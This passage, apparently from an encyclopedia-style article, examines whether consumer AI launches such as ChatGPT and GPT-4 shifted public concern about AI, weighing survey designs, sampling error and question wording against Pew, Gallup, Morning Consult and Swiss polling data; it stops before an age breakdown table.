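# Consumer AI launches and public opinion about AI risk

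## How could anyone tell that a launch changed public opinion?

A consumer launch is the release of an AI product that the general public can use directly, rather than a research paper or a tool for software developers. The best-known case is ChatGPT, a chatbot the American company OpenAI put on the web on 30 November 2022. Anyone with a free account could type a question and read a fluent answer. About 400 million people a week were using it by February 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). In October 2026 OpenAI put the number above 1.2 billion, according to *OpenAI发布GPT-6* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

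Americans became more negative about AI over much the same period. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) cites polls in which people more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those more excited than concerned by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026. This trend alone cannot show whether launches made people more afraid by showing them what AI could do, or whether using a chatbot every day makes people less afraid. Most of the research also concerns one launch, ChatGPT's, and the publics of the United States and Western Europe, so the findings may not apply to launches in general or to the rest of the world.

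Eight large launches mark out the period:

- 30 November 2022: ChatGPT, free to anyone with an account.
- 14 March 2023: GPT-4, a stronger model for ChatGPT's paying subscribers.
- 13 May 2024: GPT-4o, which gave free users a model of GPT-4's class.
- 20 January 2025: R1, a free chatbot model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.
- 25 March 2025: a much better image generator inside ChatGPT.
- 7 August 2025: GPT-5, for free and paying users alike.
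- 30 September 2025: Sora, OpenAI's app for making and sharing AI video, at first by invitation in the US and Canada.
- 8 October 2026 (Beijing time): GPT-6 in ChatGPT, for paying users first and free users a day later.

The list leaves out a lot. OpenAI launched a health feature in ChatGPT on 23 July 2026, and by 8 September *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) was describing GPT-6 Astra as the company's most capable model. With the October rollout, that makes three releases in eleven weeks. Several launches will often fall between two polls taken about three months apart.

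### Awareness, salience, concern and support for regulation

Headlines about "what people think of AI" conflate four things. Awareness is whether a person has heard of a product, or of AI at all. Salience is how important AI seems compared with other issues at a given time. Concern is how worried people say they are about AI. Support for regulation is whether they want government to act on it.

A launch can make people more aware of AI and make the subject more salient to them without changing their concern about it or their views on regulation. Suppose a school secretary who has always disliked the idea of thinking machines tells a pollster in October 2022 that she is more concerned than excited about AI. In December her nephew shows her ChatGPT, and for a few weeks she talks about AI more than about the price of petrol. When the pollster calls again, she is still more concerned than excited,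 and she still thinks that government should keep out of AI.

People can be concerned about AI without being aware of generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images). *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025, of whom 145 were not at all familiar with generative AI and another 18 first heard of it during the survey. The survey skipped the questions about use for these 163 people but still asked about their broader attitudes to AI.

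Concern also doesn't imply salience. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University pollsters asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI could threaten human survival, and 38% said very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser reads a little too much into these answers in concluding that 73% believe there is such a risk. The interviewer raised the subject, and a person can say she is somewhat concerned about something that she hadn't thought about that month and considers very unlikely. Pollsters who want to measure salience usually ask an open question, such as what the most important problem facing the country is, and count how many people mention AI.

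### Launches as focusing events

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for an event that draws public and political attention to an issue. John Kingdon coined the term in 1984 and applied it to disasters, powerful symbols and even policymakers' personal experiences. Birkland, a political scientist who studies disasters, considers this too broad. His stricter 1997 definition, which DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) discuss in *During Disaster*, covers sudden, fairly rare events that harm a definable place or community or reveal that such harm could occur. Policymakers and the public must also learn of the event at practically the same time. The cases in Birkland's *After Disaster* are earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

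Birkland speaks of *potential* focusing events because nobody can know beforehand which ones will matter. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, Congress broke a long deadlock and passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings repeatedly draw intense attention but do not often lead to new policy. DeLeo and colleagues add that a single event seldom leads to change, which tends to come after experience has accumulated.

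ChatGPT meets this definition only in part. Its arrival was sudden for the public, though hardly for OpenAI. Launches of that size were rare in 2022 but no longer are. It looked as if it could harm a definable community, people who write for a living, but it hurt nobody on the day it launched. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the term more broadly, to cover staged events such as product launches as well as sudden ones.

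After an oil spill, the company is on the defensive, and the public hears from victims and investigators. At an AI launch, the company picks the day, describes the product first, and gives people something many of them will find useful or funny. Both events may draw attention, but there is no reason to expect attention to a launch to turn into alarm. A launch's effect on opinion is also harder to measure because the company chooses the date, so the timing isn't random.

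It is unclear how far OpenAI staged the launch of ChatGPT. Rauchfleisch and colleagues describe a publicity ritual engineered to create spectacle. OpenAI's announcement (2022) was more modest, offering a free "research preview" and inviting feedback on the model's strengths and weaknesses. Sam Altman, who runs the company, spoke of an "early demo of what's possible" (The Decoder, *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*). These words fit a cautious trial at least as well as a planned worldwide event.

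### How a launch could reach people's opinions

The simplest way a launch can change opinion is by showing people what AI can do. Someone whose friend forwards her a poem or a legal letter written by a machine might revise her idea of what machines can do without opening an account. This won't necessarily frighten her, since ChatGPT's first users shared its silly mistakes as well as its fluent answers. Not every demonstration spreads widely. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E was already available to the public but caused much less discussion, perhaps because more people work with text than with pictures, as Rauchfleisch and colleagues suggest.

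Using the product is a different experience from seeing what it can do. A person who has spent a month drafting emails with a chatbot knows where it fails and may have begun to wonder whether her job is safe. News coverage reaches people who will never try the product. Experts and politicians also use a launch as an occasion to speak, and their statements can change minds whether or not they have much to do with the product.

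*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) polled the audience of a public lecture on AI risk at Harvard University and matched 89 people's answers from before and after it. Their mean estimate of the existential risk from AI rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the share who felt very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17% to 28%. So speakers can change the views of a willing audience, at least immediately. But these people had chosen to attend and already put the risk at about one in two on average, and the study had no comparison group that missed the event.

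If using the product calms some people and headlines alarm others, average concern may stay flat even though many people have changed their minds.

### What each study design must assume

A launch changed public opinion if people now think differently from how they would have thought without it. Nobody can observe what they would have thought, so every study needs a substitute for it, and study designs differ mainly in how good that substitute is.

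The weakest common design is a pair of repeated cross-sections: a pollster puts the same question to one sample before the launch and to a new sample after it. Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe (2026), in *Analyzing the impact of events through surveys*, work out what such a comparison contains. In simplified notation:

measured change = effect of the event + X + T + A + M

X is the effect of differences between the two groups of respondents. If the second sample includes more retired people, and retired people worry more about AI, concern will seem to have risen. T is the effect of everything else that happened between the polls, such as other launches, layoffs or a film about killer robots. A is the effect of anticipation. When a company advertises a release for weeks, some people react before it comes out, so the "before" poll already includes part of the launch's effect. M is the effect of changes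 in how honestly or carefully people answer. Anyone who reads the measured change as the effect of the launch assumes that these four terms are all zero or cancel out. When the polls are a year apart, T alone makes this assumption hard to believe.

Average opinion can change without anyone changing their mind, because different people are speaking. This composition effect is worst where nobody draws a sample, as on social media. *Last Week with ChatGPT* (2023) compared comments on the Chinese platform Weibo before and after the release of GPT-4 and found fewer neutral ones afterwards, but different people may have been commenting. Rauchfleisch and colleagues attribute most of the growing criticism of ChatGPT on Twitter to a composition effect.

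A panel survey questions the same people twice, which avoids mistaking differences between two samples for a change in opinion, provided that those who drop out resemble those who stay. However, the first interview can affect the second, a problem survey researchers call panel conditioning. Respondents may repeat their earlier answer, which hides real change, or they may start to follow AI in the news because they were asked about it. A panel also does not separate the effect of a launch from the effects of other events in the same months. Unlike separate samples, it can show which people changed their views. But if the people who took up ChatGPT grew less worried than the rest, they may already have been growing less worried before they signed up.

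To reduce T, researchers can use a survey that was already under way when the event occurred. Suppose that interviews run from 21 November to 11 December 2022, and ChatGPT appears on the tenth day. The researcher compares the people who answered before that day with the people who answered after it. According to Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández (2020), in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, this comparison assumes that nothing else in those weeks changed the answers and that the day on which a person answers is unrelated to their opinions. The second assumption often fails, because interviewers work through regions in turn and some people are much harder to reach than others.

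Muñoz and colleagues also warn about events whose timing somebody controls, such as a scandal that a partisan newspaper holds back until a bigger story will overshadow it. A company could similarly wait for a favourable week to launch, and the comparison would then mix the effect of the launch with the effect of whatever made that week favourable.

This design produces too many false positives even when nobody has manipulated the date. *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs* reports more than 45 million placebo tests, which look for effects of events that never happened, on surveys from 40 countries. The usual methods should find an effect in 5% of such tests, but they found one more than twice as often. The main causes were changes in who was answering as the interviews went on and trends in opinion that were already under way. Studies of AI launches can also miss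 a real effect. Most people who answered in early December 2022 had probably not yet heard of ChatGPT, so finding no effect within eleven days would be weak evidence about the following year.

A randomised experiment gives the best evidence of cause. The researcher randomly assigns some people to try a chatbot or read an article about it, then asks everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, and they answer at the same time, so neither existing differences between the groups nor timing can explain a difference in their answers. The researcher must still assume that people do not drop out of one group more than the other, and that using a chatbot for half an hour in a study resembles using one in ordinary life.

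Experiments give the strongest evidence about cause, but they answer a narrower question than the one most people are asking. Bertoli and colleagues count everyone who lived through an event as exposed to it, including people who never noticed it. By that definition, the effect of a launch is the combined effect of all the ways it influences opinion, averaged over the whole population. An experiment isolates one of those ways, usually for a few minutes, among people who already live in a world with ChatGPT, and researchers cannot randomly assign launches to countries. A sensible reader will therefore want to see experimental results agree with those from weaker designs before drawing a large conclusion.

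### How big a change a poll can detect

Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people in October and another 1,000 in December whether AI worries them, and about half say yes each time. Each poll's standard error, the typical size of its chance error, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. The difference between the polls includes both chance errors, so its standard error is √2 times as large, about 2.2 points.

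Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, here 4.4 points. But a true change of exactly 4.4 points would pass that test only half the time, because chance lowers the measured figure as often as it raises it. For an 80% chance of passing, the true change must be 0.84 standard errors larger, for a total of 2.8 standard errors, or about 6 points (2.8 × 2.2). If a launch raised concern by 3 points, or some eight million American adults, this pair of polls would fail to detect the change as significant roughly three times in four. A finding of "no significant change" after a launch is therefore weak evidence that opinion stayed the same.

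The same arithmetic gives very different thresholds for other studies:

| Comparison (share near 50%) | Change with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| Two polls of 5,000 | 3 points |
| Panel of 1,000, if the two answers correlate at 0.6 | 4 points |
| Two polls of 1,000 | 6 points |
| Two polls of 1,000, if weighting raises the variance by half | 8 points |
| One survey with 1,700 interviews before the event and 300 after | 9 points |
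| Adults under 30 only, 200 in each poll | 14 points |

Pollsters count some respondents more heavily than others to make the sample match the population. The table includes this weighting because it adds to the chance error. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* recommends looking at a run of polls, since almost any two on their own are too imprecise to measure a change in an election race. The same advice applies to polls about AI.

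### Who answers, and what the pollster asks

The arithmetic above covers only chance error and assumes a probability sample, which a pollster draws at random from the population, for instance from a list of home addresses. Many polls about AI instead use opt-in samples of people who chose to join, often through an advertisement that promised a reward. These polls are cheap and quick, so they tend to appear within days of a launch.

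Opt-in polls are also less accurate than probability-based ones. In 2021 Pew gave the same questionnaire to three samples of each kind, nearly 30,000 people in all, and compared the results with 28 benchmarks such as official statistics. The average error was 2.6 points in the probability samples and 5.8 in the opt-in ones, according to Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* shows that the opt-in error reached 11.2 points for adults under 30, against 2.6 for those over 64. Opt-in polls are therefore least accurate for young adults, who matter a great deal here because they are keen users of chatbots.

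Much of the error comes from people who click through surveys for the reward and tend to say yes to everything. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, included four questions designed to catch them in a survey of 11,114 people. One respondent in ten claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 18% were caught by at least one of the four questions. Removing these respondents improved the data somewhat. Checking names against a voter register made the data slightly worse, because it mostly removed honest people who preferred not to give their address. A constant bias of this kind would cancel out when comparing two polls by the same firm, but it is not known whether the bias is constant.

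The wording of a question affects poll results even when the sampling is good. In November 2026 Roser compared five American surveys, by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. All of them used probability samples, and all found more people negative about AI than positive. Pew lets people say that they are equally concerned and excited, and 37% did so, while 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited. Quinnipiac asked whether AI will do more harm or more good, and 55% said harm and 34% said good. The negative shares are nearly the same, but Quinnipiac's positive share is almost four times as large, most likely because many mildly hopeful people choose a middle answer when they can, though the two questions also differ in substance. Someone who compared one firm's poll from before a launch with the other's from after it could therefore report a 25-point change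 in enthusiasm that never happened.

Even a single firm can change the wording of a question between surveys. In November 2021, a year before ChatGPT's launch, Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition that mentioned recognising speech or pictures. By 2026 it asked about "artificial intelligence (AI)" and had dropped the definition. The answer options stayed the same, and Pew reports the results as one trend, but some of the difference between the 2021 and 2026 figures may come from the change in wording.

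## Did concern about AI rise after ChatGPT?

Concern about AI rose sharply in the United States after ChatGPT's launch, then levelled off. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans six times since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In a second series, Pew Research Center (2026) asks how much they have heard or read about AI. The table shows the results of both series in per cent.

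| Dates of interviews | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Heard "a lot" about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | – |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 26 |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 33 |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 40 |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 47 |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 48 (February) |

The first survey took place a year before ChatGPT's launch and the second within three weeks after it, but their results were nearly the same. Concern then rose 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, equivalent to about 37 million adults. Alec Tyson of Pew told TechNewsWorld that this was "a notable shift in public opinion."

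Chance cannot explain a change of this size. About 11,000 people answered each survey, so the standard error of the difference is roughly 0.7 points, or about 1 point if weighting doubles the variance. A change in who answered is also unlikely to explain it, because both surveys drew on Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, a standing probability sample. In December 2022, 11,004 of the 12,448 members invited replied. With a response rate that high, most people who answered in August had probably also answered in December, although Pew publishes the results as separate snapshots and doesn't track individuals between them.

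The 14-point rise is easy to misread because the question asks people to compare their excitement with their concern. Someone who felt both equally in December and had lost their excitement by August would move into the "more concerned" group without being any more worried. The group with mixed feelings shrank by 10 points and the excited group by 5, so some of the rise may reflect disappointment or boredom. These seem unlikely to explain most of it, given what people were reading about AI that spring, but the question can't separate lost excitement from increased worry.

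Pew worded the question identically in December 2022 and August 2023, so a wording change can't explain the 14-point jump between those surveys. Pew had changed the wording earlier, between 2021 and December 2022, by removing the definition that opened the question. However, the questionnaire published by Pew Research Center (2023) shows that respondents read nearly the same definition at the start of the preceding question. The new wording could still have hidden a small real change between 2021 and 2022.

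### Why opinion had barely moved in December 2022

Pew Research Center began its December interviews twelve days after ChatGPT's launch. *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* describes the results as "about the same" as those of the year before. These results do not prove that the launch had no effect on opinion, or that something else must have changed it in 2023.

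Most Americans probably didn't yet know about ChatGPT. Pew Research Center surveyed 10,701 American adults on 13–19 March 2023, three and a half months after the launch, and found that 18% had heard a lot about ChatGPT, 39% had heard a little and 42% had heard nothing at all (*A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT, but few have tried*, 2023). Only 14% had used it. Among people with a postgraduate degree, 79% had heard at least a little about it, compared with 41% of those who had never gone beyond high school. Many Americans hadn't heard of ChatGPT even though it had passed 100 million monthly users worldwide within two months of its launch, making it the fastest-growing web application up to then.

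In mid-December the number who had heard of it must have been smaller still. The December survey is therefore best treated as a baseline, although it was taken two weeks after ChatGPT's release. It shows that those first two weeks didn't alarm the public. Together with the 2021 survey, it also shows that concern was not already rising before the jump, unless the change in wording hid an increase.

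The December survey also gives some idea of what Americans then understood by AI. Pew asked respondents six questions about where they might encounter it. The correct answers included fitness trackers that analyse sleep, email services that filter spam, playlist recommendations, and security cameras that recognise a stranger at the door. Only 30% got all six right. Eight months later, many people would have associated AI with a program that writes essays.

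Polls from before and after ChatGPT's launch are hard to compare because respondents may have had different technologies in mind. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion research by a British institute that studies AI policy, lists AI being "a varied and shifting concept" among the basic difficulties of the field. Someone who was relaxed about AI in 2022, thinking of spam filters, and uneasy about it in 2023, thinking of machines that write essays, may have held both opinions all along. If ChatGPT changed what people think of as AI, it did affect public opinion about AI, but that is different from making people more worried about the same technology.

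### Who became more concerned

Concern rose in every part of the public that Pew looked at, including all age groups, where the increases ran from 13 to 16 points according to figures in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. A comparison of people who had heard different amounts about AI is more revealing. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* gives the following shares of people who were more concerned than excited:

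| How much people had heard about AI | December 2022 | August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A lot | 31 | 47 |
| A little | 39 | 58 |

In both surveys, people who had heard a lot about AI were less concerned than those who had heard a little. The share who had heard a lot grew by 7 points between the surveys. If each group had kept its December level of concern, this growth would have left the national figure unchanged or lowered it by about a point. So the rise didn't come from people hearing more about AI and adopting the views of those who had already heard a lot. Concern rose at each level of awareness, which suggests that what people were hearing had changed. This is consistent with the later surveys, in which the share who had heard a lot kept rising, from 33% to 48%, while concern stayed the same.

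Using ChatGPT can't have been the main cause either. Only about one adult in seven had tried it by March 2023. Even if a third of them had joined the "more concerned" group because of it, that would have added less than 5 points to the national figure. This estimate is rough, since more people had tried ChatGPT by August, but by this estimate, most of the 14-point rise came from people who had never used a chatbot and had heard about AI from the media or from people they knew.

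### Other American surveys

Three other projects surveyed Americans in 2021 and again in the spring of 2023. All are weaker evidence than Pew's surveys because their samples were smaller and their first surveys took place more than a year before ChatGPT's launch. They are still useful because they included different questions and two of them finished months before Pew's August survey.

Morning Consult, a polling company, ran one of them for Stevens Institute of Technology, a university in New Jersey. It surveyed about 2,200 adults online on whether the positives of greater AI adoption in everyday life outweigh the negatives. On 8–10 September 2021, 48% said that they did, according to Morning Consult's *A Perspective of Americans' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2021). By 25–27 April 2023 this had fallen to 38%, and nearly as many, 36%, now thought that the negatives outweighed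 the positives, according to its *TechPulse 2023* (2023). As in Pew's surveys, people's sense of how much they knew about AI changed much less than their opinion of it. In both years 47% said they knew a little, and about one in nine had never heard of it.

The fall extended to matters that have little to do with chatbots. Fewer people expected AI to reduce the risk to humans in dangerous jobs (down 10 points) or to help national security (down 7). People had become more doubtful of all ten possible benefits that Morning Consult asked about. This may mean that the public came to view AI less favorably in general. But a fall of similar size on every item could also occur if the second sample happened to contain more people who dislike technology, or more who say "don't know" to everything. These questions alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but Pew's larger and better samples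 showed a change in the same direction, which makes the first more likely.

Jason Jones and Steven Skiena of Stony Brook University surveyed nearly 500 adults in March 2021 and a new group of about the same size in April 2023. They asked for opinions on three statements about artificial general intelligence, which they described as a computer system that can perform any intellectual task a human can: that it is possible to build, that it should be built, and that it should have the same rights as a human being. Stony Brook University's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI* (2024) reports two significant changes. People had become more convinced that such a system is possible and more firmly opposed to giving it rights. Opinion on whether it should be built did not change significantly, and both groups leaned slightly in favour.

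The study is too weak to establish that ChatGPT changed Americans' idea of what machines can do but not their view of whether to keep building them. That pattern is plausible, and it fits the idea of a launch as a demonstration. But with 500 people in each group, a share near one half would have to move by about 9 points to have an 80% chance of showing up as significant, so the study could have missed a sizeable drop in support for the second statement. The two samples also came from different platforms. Google closed its survey service in late 2022, so the researchers took the second sample from Prolific, which pays people to answer researchers' questions. The university calls both samples random and representative, which is generous to an opt-in sample whose members are probably more at ease with computers than the average adult. Such people might be readier to believe that artificial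 general intelligence is possible, whether or not anyone had launched a chatbot.

The third project is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS), run by the Sentience Institute, a non-profit that studies how people regard digital minds. The institute asked 1,232 adults 86 questions in November and December 2021, and asked the same questions of a separate sample of 1,169 in the spring of 2023. Its *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT* reports that people felt significantly more threatened by AI in 2023 and gave more support to bans on technology that might make AI sentient. They also attributed more of a mind to AI systems and showed more moral concern for them. People seem to have started taking AI more seriously, both as a danger and as something that might have feelings.

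The institute's announcement gives the direction of these changes but not their size. Its most striking numbers, such as the 63% who would ban artificial general intelligence smarter than humans and the 69% who would ban sentient AI, are levels from 2023 and don't show whether concern rose. The changes also can't be attributed to ChatGPT alone. The institute points to two other events of 2022: Google engineer Blake Lemoine publicly suggested that an AI system there might be sentient, and the image generator Stable Diffusion came out.

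All three projects share this problem with their starting dates. The change they found could have happened at any time in the 18 months or more between their surveys, and most of that time passed before ChatGPT existed. *Americans' Support for AI Development* (2024) raises a related problem with the research in general, which is that careful studies of opinion on AI, including Jones and Skiena's, measured it only once or once a year. The paper proposes asking a question every day instead. Nobody has published a daily series that covers the period before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

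Comparing the surveys still gives a rough idea of the timing. Responses to Pew's question hardly changed between November 2021 and December 2022. By late April 2023, Morning Consult had already found a 10-point fall in optimism. If both surveys were tracking the same mood, much of the shift took place in the first four months of 2023. That is a big assumption, since their questions and samples differ.

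### Switzerland

There is less evidence from outside the United States that covers both before and after the launch. The best comes from a Swiss study, *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025), which compared 1,514 people surveyed between 20 January and 12 February 2022 with 1,488 surveyed between 26 July and 22 August 2023. The second survey overlapped with Pew's August survey. A polling company set quotas for age, gender and language region, and weighted the answers to match the census.

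The researchers asked how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each of seven decisions: identifying fake news on a social network, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing whom to invite to a job interview, stopping a course of medical treatment, and releasing a prisoner. Before the questions, respondents read an explanation of AI with examples such as Siri, self-driving cars and facial recognition, and instructions to leave aside "unrealistic" systems like those in the *Terminator* films.

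Averaged over the seven decisions, the share answering "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%, and the share answering "definitely acceptable" fell from 13% to 10%. The milder answers changed little. The total share who objected, strongly or mildly, rose from 47% to 52%. So part of the 6-point rise in "not acceptable at all" came from people who would have objected mildly before, and that rise slightly overstates how many new opponents there were.

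Acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven cases according to the caption of the paper's main chart, but in five according to the text. Demand for human control rose significantly for five decisions, and the text may use that figure by mistake.

A second question asked who should make each decision, with four possible answers ranging from AI alone to a human alone. Support for a human alone rose from 18% in 2022 to 26% in 2023. The researchers group the two middle answers as human-AI collaboration. Two thirds of the Swiss still chose one of these in 2023, down from 72%. Most of that drop came from people who in 2022 would have let the AI decide while a human checked.

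If ChatGPT's launch lowered acceptance of AI for setting insurance premiums or releasing prisoners, people must have extended their feelings about a chatbot, or about the news that followed it, to quite different systems. This would include people who had just read a sober definition of AI. Baumann and colleagues doubt that the definition shaped every respondent's idea of AI. Some may have pictured a far more independent machine than the statistical models that banks use.

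The changes also differed widely between groups. In Switzerland, acceptance of AI in medical diagnosis, measured on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 2.68 to 2.40 among people with the least education but barely changed among university graduates (2.97 to 2.92). Morning Consult found the reverse in the United States, where the belief that AI's positives outweigh its negatives fell by 17 points among people with a bachelor's degree and by 9 among those without one. The Americans with degrees had started out much more optimistic, so they had further to fall, and the Swiss group with the least education contained only about 330 people in each survey. Even so, the contrast is a reason not to claim that a launch mainly frightens people with any particular level of education.

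The gap between Switzerland's language regions is harder to explain. In 2022, roughly three in ten French speakers and the same share of German speakers thought that only a human should decide whether to stop a patient's treatment. In 2023, 56% of French speakers and 32% of German speakers thought so. Both groups got access to ChatGPT on the same day. Baumann and colleagues suggest that French-language and German-language media may have presented AI differently. They found that the share of Swiss news mentioning AI had tripled, but they didn't compare what the outlets wrote. The 26-point rise among French speakers on this one question might also be partly due to chance or to a change in who answered. If the difference between the regions is real, though, ChatGPT alone can't have produced it.

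The study compares two surveys taken a year and a half apart, so it can't show that the boom in generative AI caused the drop in acceptance. The researchers write that the boom "is associated with" lower acceptance and acknowledge that they haven't identified the cause. Of the Swiss respondents in 2023, 96% had heard of ChatGPT and 45% had tried it. The researchers also warn against applying the results to other countries. A British survey from before the boom can't serve as a baseline for the Swiss study or any other survey, because it covered much more general uses of AI, including virtual assistants. Its finding that people saw more benefit than cause for concern in AI is therefore not further evidence of a decline.

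### How much of the rise can be credited to the launch?

Between Pew's interviews of December 2022 and those of August 2023, Americans could have heard about all of the following:

- 7 February: Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Within days it had declared its love to a reporter from the *New York Times*.
- 14 March: OpenAI released GPT-4.
- 22 March: the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technology, published an open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
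- 1 May: news broke that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, had left Google and wished to speak freely about its risks.
- 2 May: Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike, with the use of AI among the points in dispute.
- 16 May: Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate hearing that the government should regulate powerful AI models.
- 30 May: the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists in signing a single sentence that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.
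- 12 July: a new *Mission: Impossible* film opened in American cinemas, with a rogue AI as the villain.

Pew's data don't show how much each event contributed to the 14 points, because Pew took only one measurement before all of them and one after. To separate their effects, a researcher would need surveys between the events, or groups of people who heard about some and missed others. The closest available evidence is Morning Consult's April survey, which came before Hinton's departure, the hearing and the extinction statement. Optimism had already fallen a long way by then, so these three events are unlikely to have started the shift, though they may have added to it.

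A natural reply is that there is no need to separate the effect of ChatGPT's launch from the effects of the other events on the list, because ChatGPT caused most of them. Without it, few senators would have heard of OpenAI. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the May hearing, opened it by playing a computer imitation of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. If an event's effect includes everything that follows from it, as in the definition Bertoli and colleagues use, then the warnings, the hearing and the headlines are part of the launch's effect.

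This argument is good and probably right about the hearing, but it works less well for other items. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT, and would surely have released GPT-4 in some form. Microsoft's Bing chatbot also ran on GPT-4, and the open letter called on laboratories not to go beyond GPT-4's level. If ChatGPT had never appeared and GPT-4 had been the public's first experience of a fluent chatbot, in spring 2023, the letter might have been much the same and newspaper coverage just as excited. Americans might have become more concerned a few months later than they did.

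The answer therefore depends on what we assume would have happened instead of the launch. If no company had offered the public a capable chatbot before August 2023, most of the 14-point rise in concern would probably not have happened. Concern had been flat for a year, it rose at every level of awareness, and no other development in AI during those months was nearly as prominent. A general turn against technology could also have contributed, but to measure it, pollsters would have had to ask the same question over the same months about a technology that had not been in the news.

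If OpenAI would otherwise have held ChatGPT back only until GPT-4 was ready, the launch may have changed little except when concern rose. The 2023 rise is also almost no guide to how a launch alone affects concern, because the public never encountered ChatGPT without warnings such as a famous scientist's resignation and an open letter.

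## Have later launches moved opinion?

In every survey since August 2023, between 50% and 52% of Americans have told Pew Research Center that they are more concerned than excited about AI. Over those three years, the public got access to GPT-4o, DeepSeek's R1, ChatGPT's new image generator, GPT-5 and Sora, along with dozens of smaller products. If each of these five launches had permanently raised concern by one point, the figure would have been about 57% in June 2026. It was 52%, the same as in August 2023, and chance could plausibly mask a change of about 3 points at most. Either the launches had almost no lasting effect on the answers, or other things lowered concern by about as much as the launches raised it.

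Opinion has moved more in Gallup's polling with Bentley University than in Pew's. Gallup and Bentley ask Americans whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who answered "more harm" fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in May 2026. Gallup's series, like Pew's, ends about where it began, but the drop in between suggests that Pew's plateau is partly a result of the question Pew asked.

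Three things could explain why Pew's surveys show no clear rise in worry after later launches. Launches may have lost their novelty, Pew's question may be unable to detect increases in worry, or some groups may have become more worried while others became less so.

### Did launches lose their novelty?

ChatGPT could surprise people in a way that later products couldn't, because few people now would first learn about AI from a launch. By June 2025, 95% of Americans had heard at least a little about AI, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025).

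A launch can still show people that AI has improved, but not everyone is impressed. In May 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), an American think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, showed registered voters OpenAI's videos of GPT-4o. AIPI's *Poll* reports that 40% found the demonstrations more impressive than they had expected from AI and 38% found them less impressive, which suggests that expectations had risen about as fast as the technology. Among voters aged 65 and over, 34% found them more impressive than expected and 41% less.

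Lost novelty may well explain why no later launch was followed by a jump like that of 2023, but it doesn't explain why opinion kept moving in parts of the public. Concern among Americans under 30 rose by 16 points between 2024 and 2026, when few of them can have been new to chatbots. AI was also still surprising people. In March 2026 a slight majority said that it was developing faster than they had expected, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

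### What Pew's question can't register

Because Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement, someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is now much more concerned gives the same answer both times. Only 10% of Americans were more excited than concerned in August 2023, so most of any further rise in the share who are more concerned had to come from the 36% who felt both equally. Some of those people may have grown both more excited and more concerned, which would also leave their answer unchanged.

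Answers to several other questions suggest that worry did deepen. In Pew Research Center's surveys, the share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, while Pew's headline figure moved by one point. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) shows a later rise in personal worry. The share of people with jobs who were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete was 24% in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026.

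Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm that works for Democrats, found that AI also gained more importance to the public in the year to January 2026 than any other issue it tracked, though AI still ranked only 29th of 39. Pew's question would not detect such a change.

The Pew and Gallup results may differ because Pew asks how people feel about AI, while Gallup asks what AI does. Someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2025 could decide a year later that AI does more harm than good, and only Gallup would record the change. Pew's middle answer is a less likely explanation. People who choose it can become much more worried without changing their answer, but Gallup also offers a middle answer, which 52% chose in 2026, and the share who see more harm than good still rose by 8 points in a year.

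### Young adults and the middle-aged moved in opposite directions

Pew Research Center's results by age best support the idea that opposite shifts in opinion cancel out. The table shows the percentage of each age group who were more concerned than excited.

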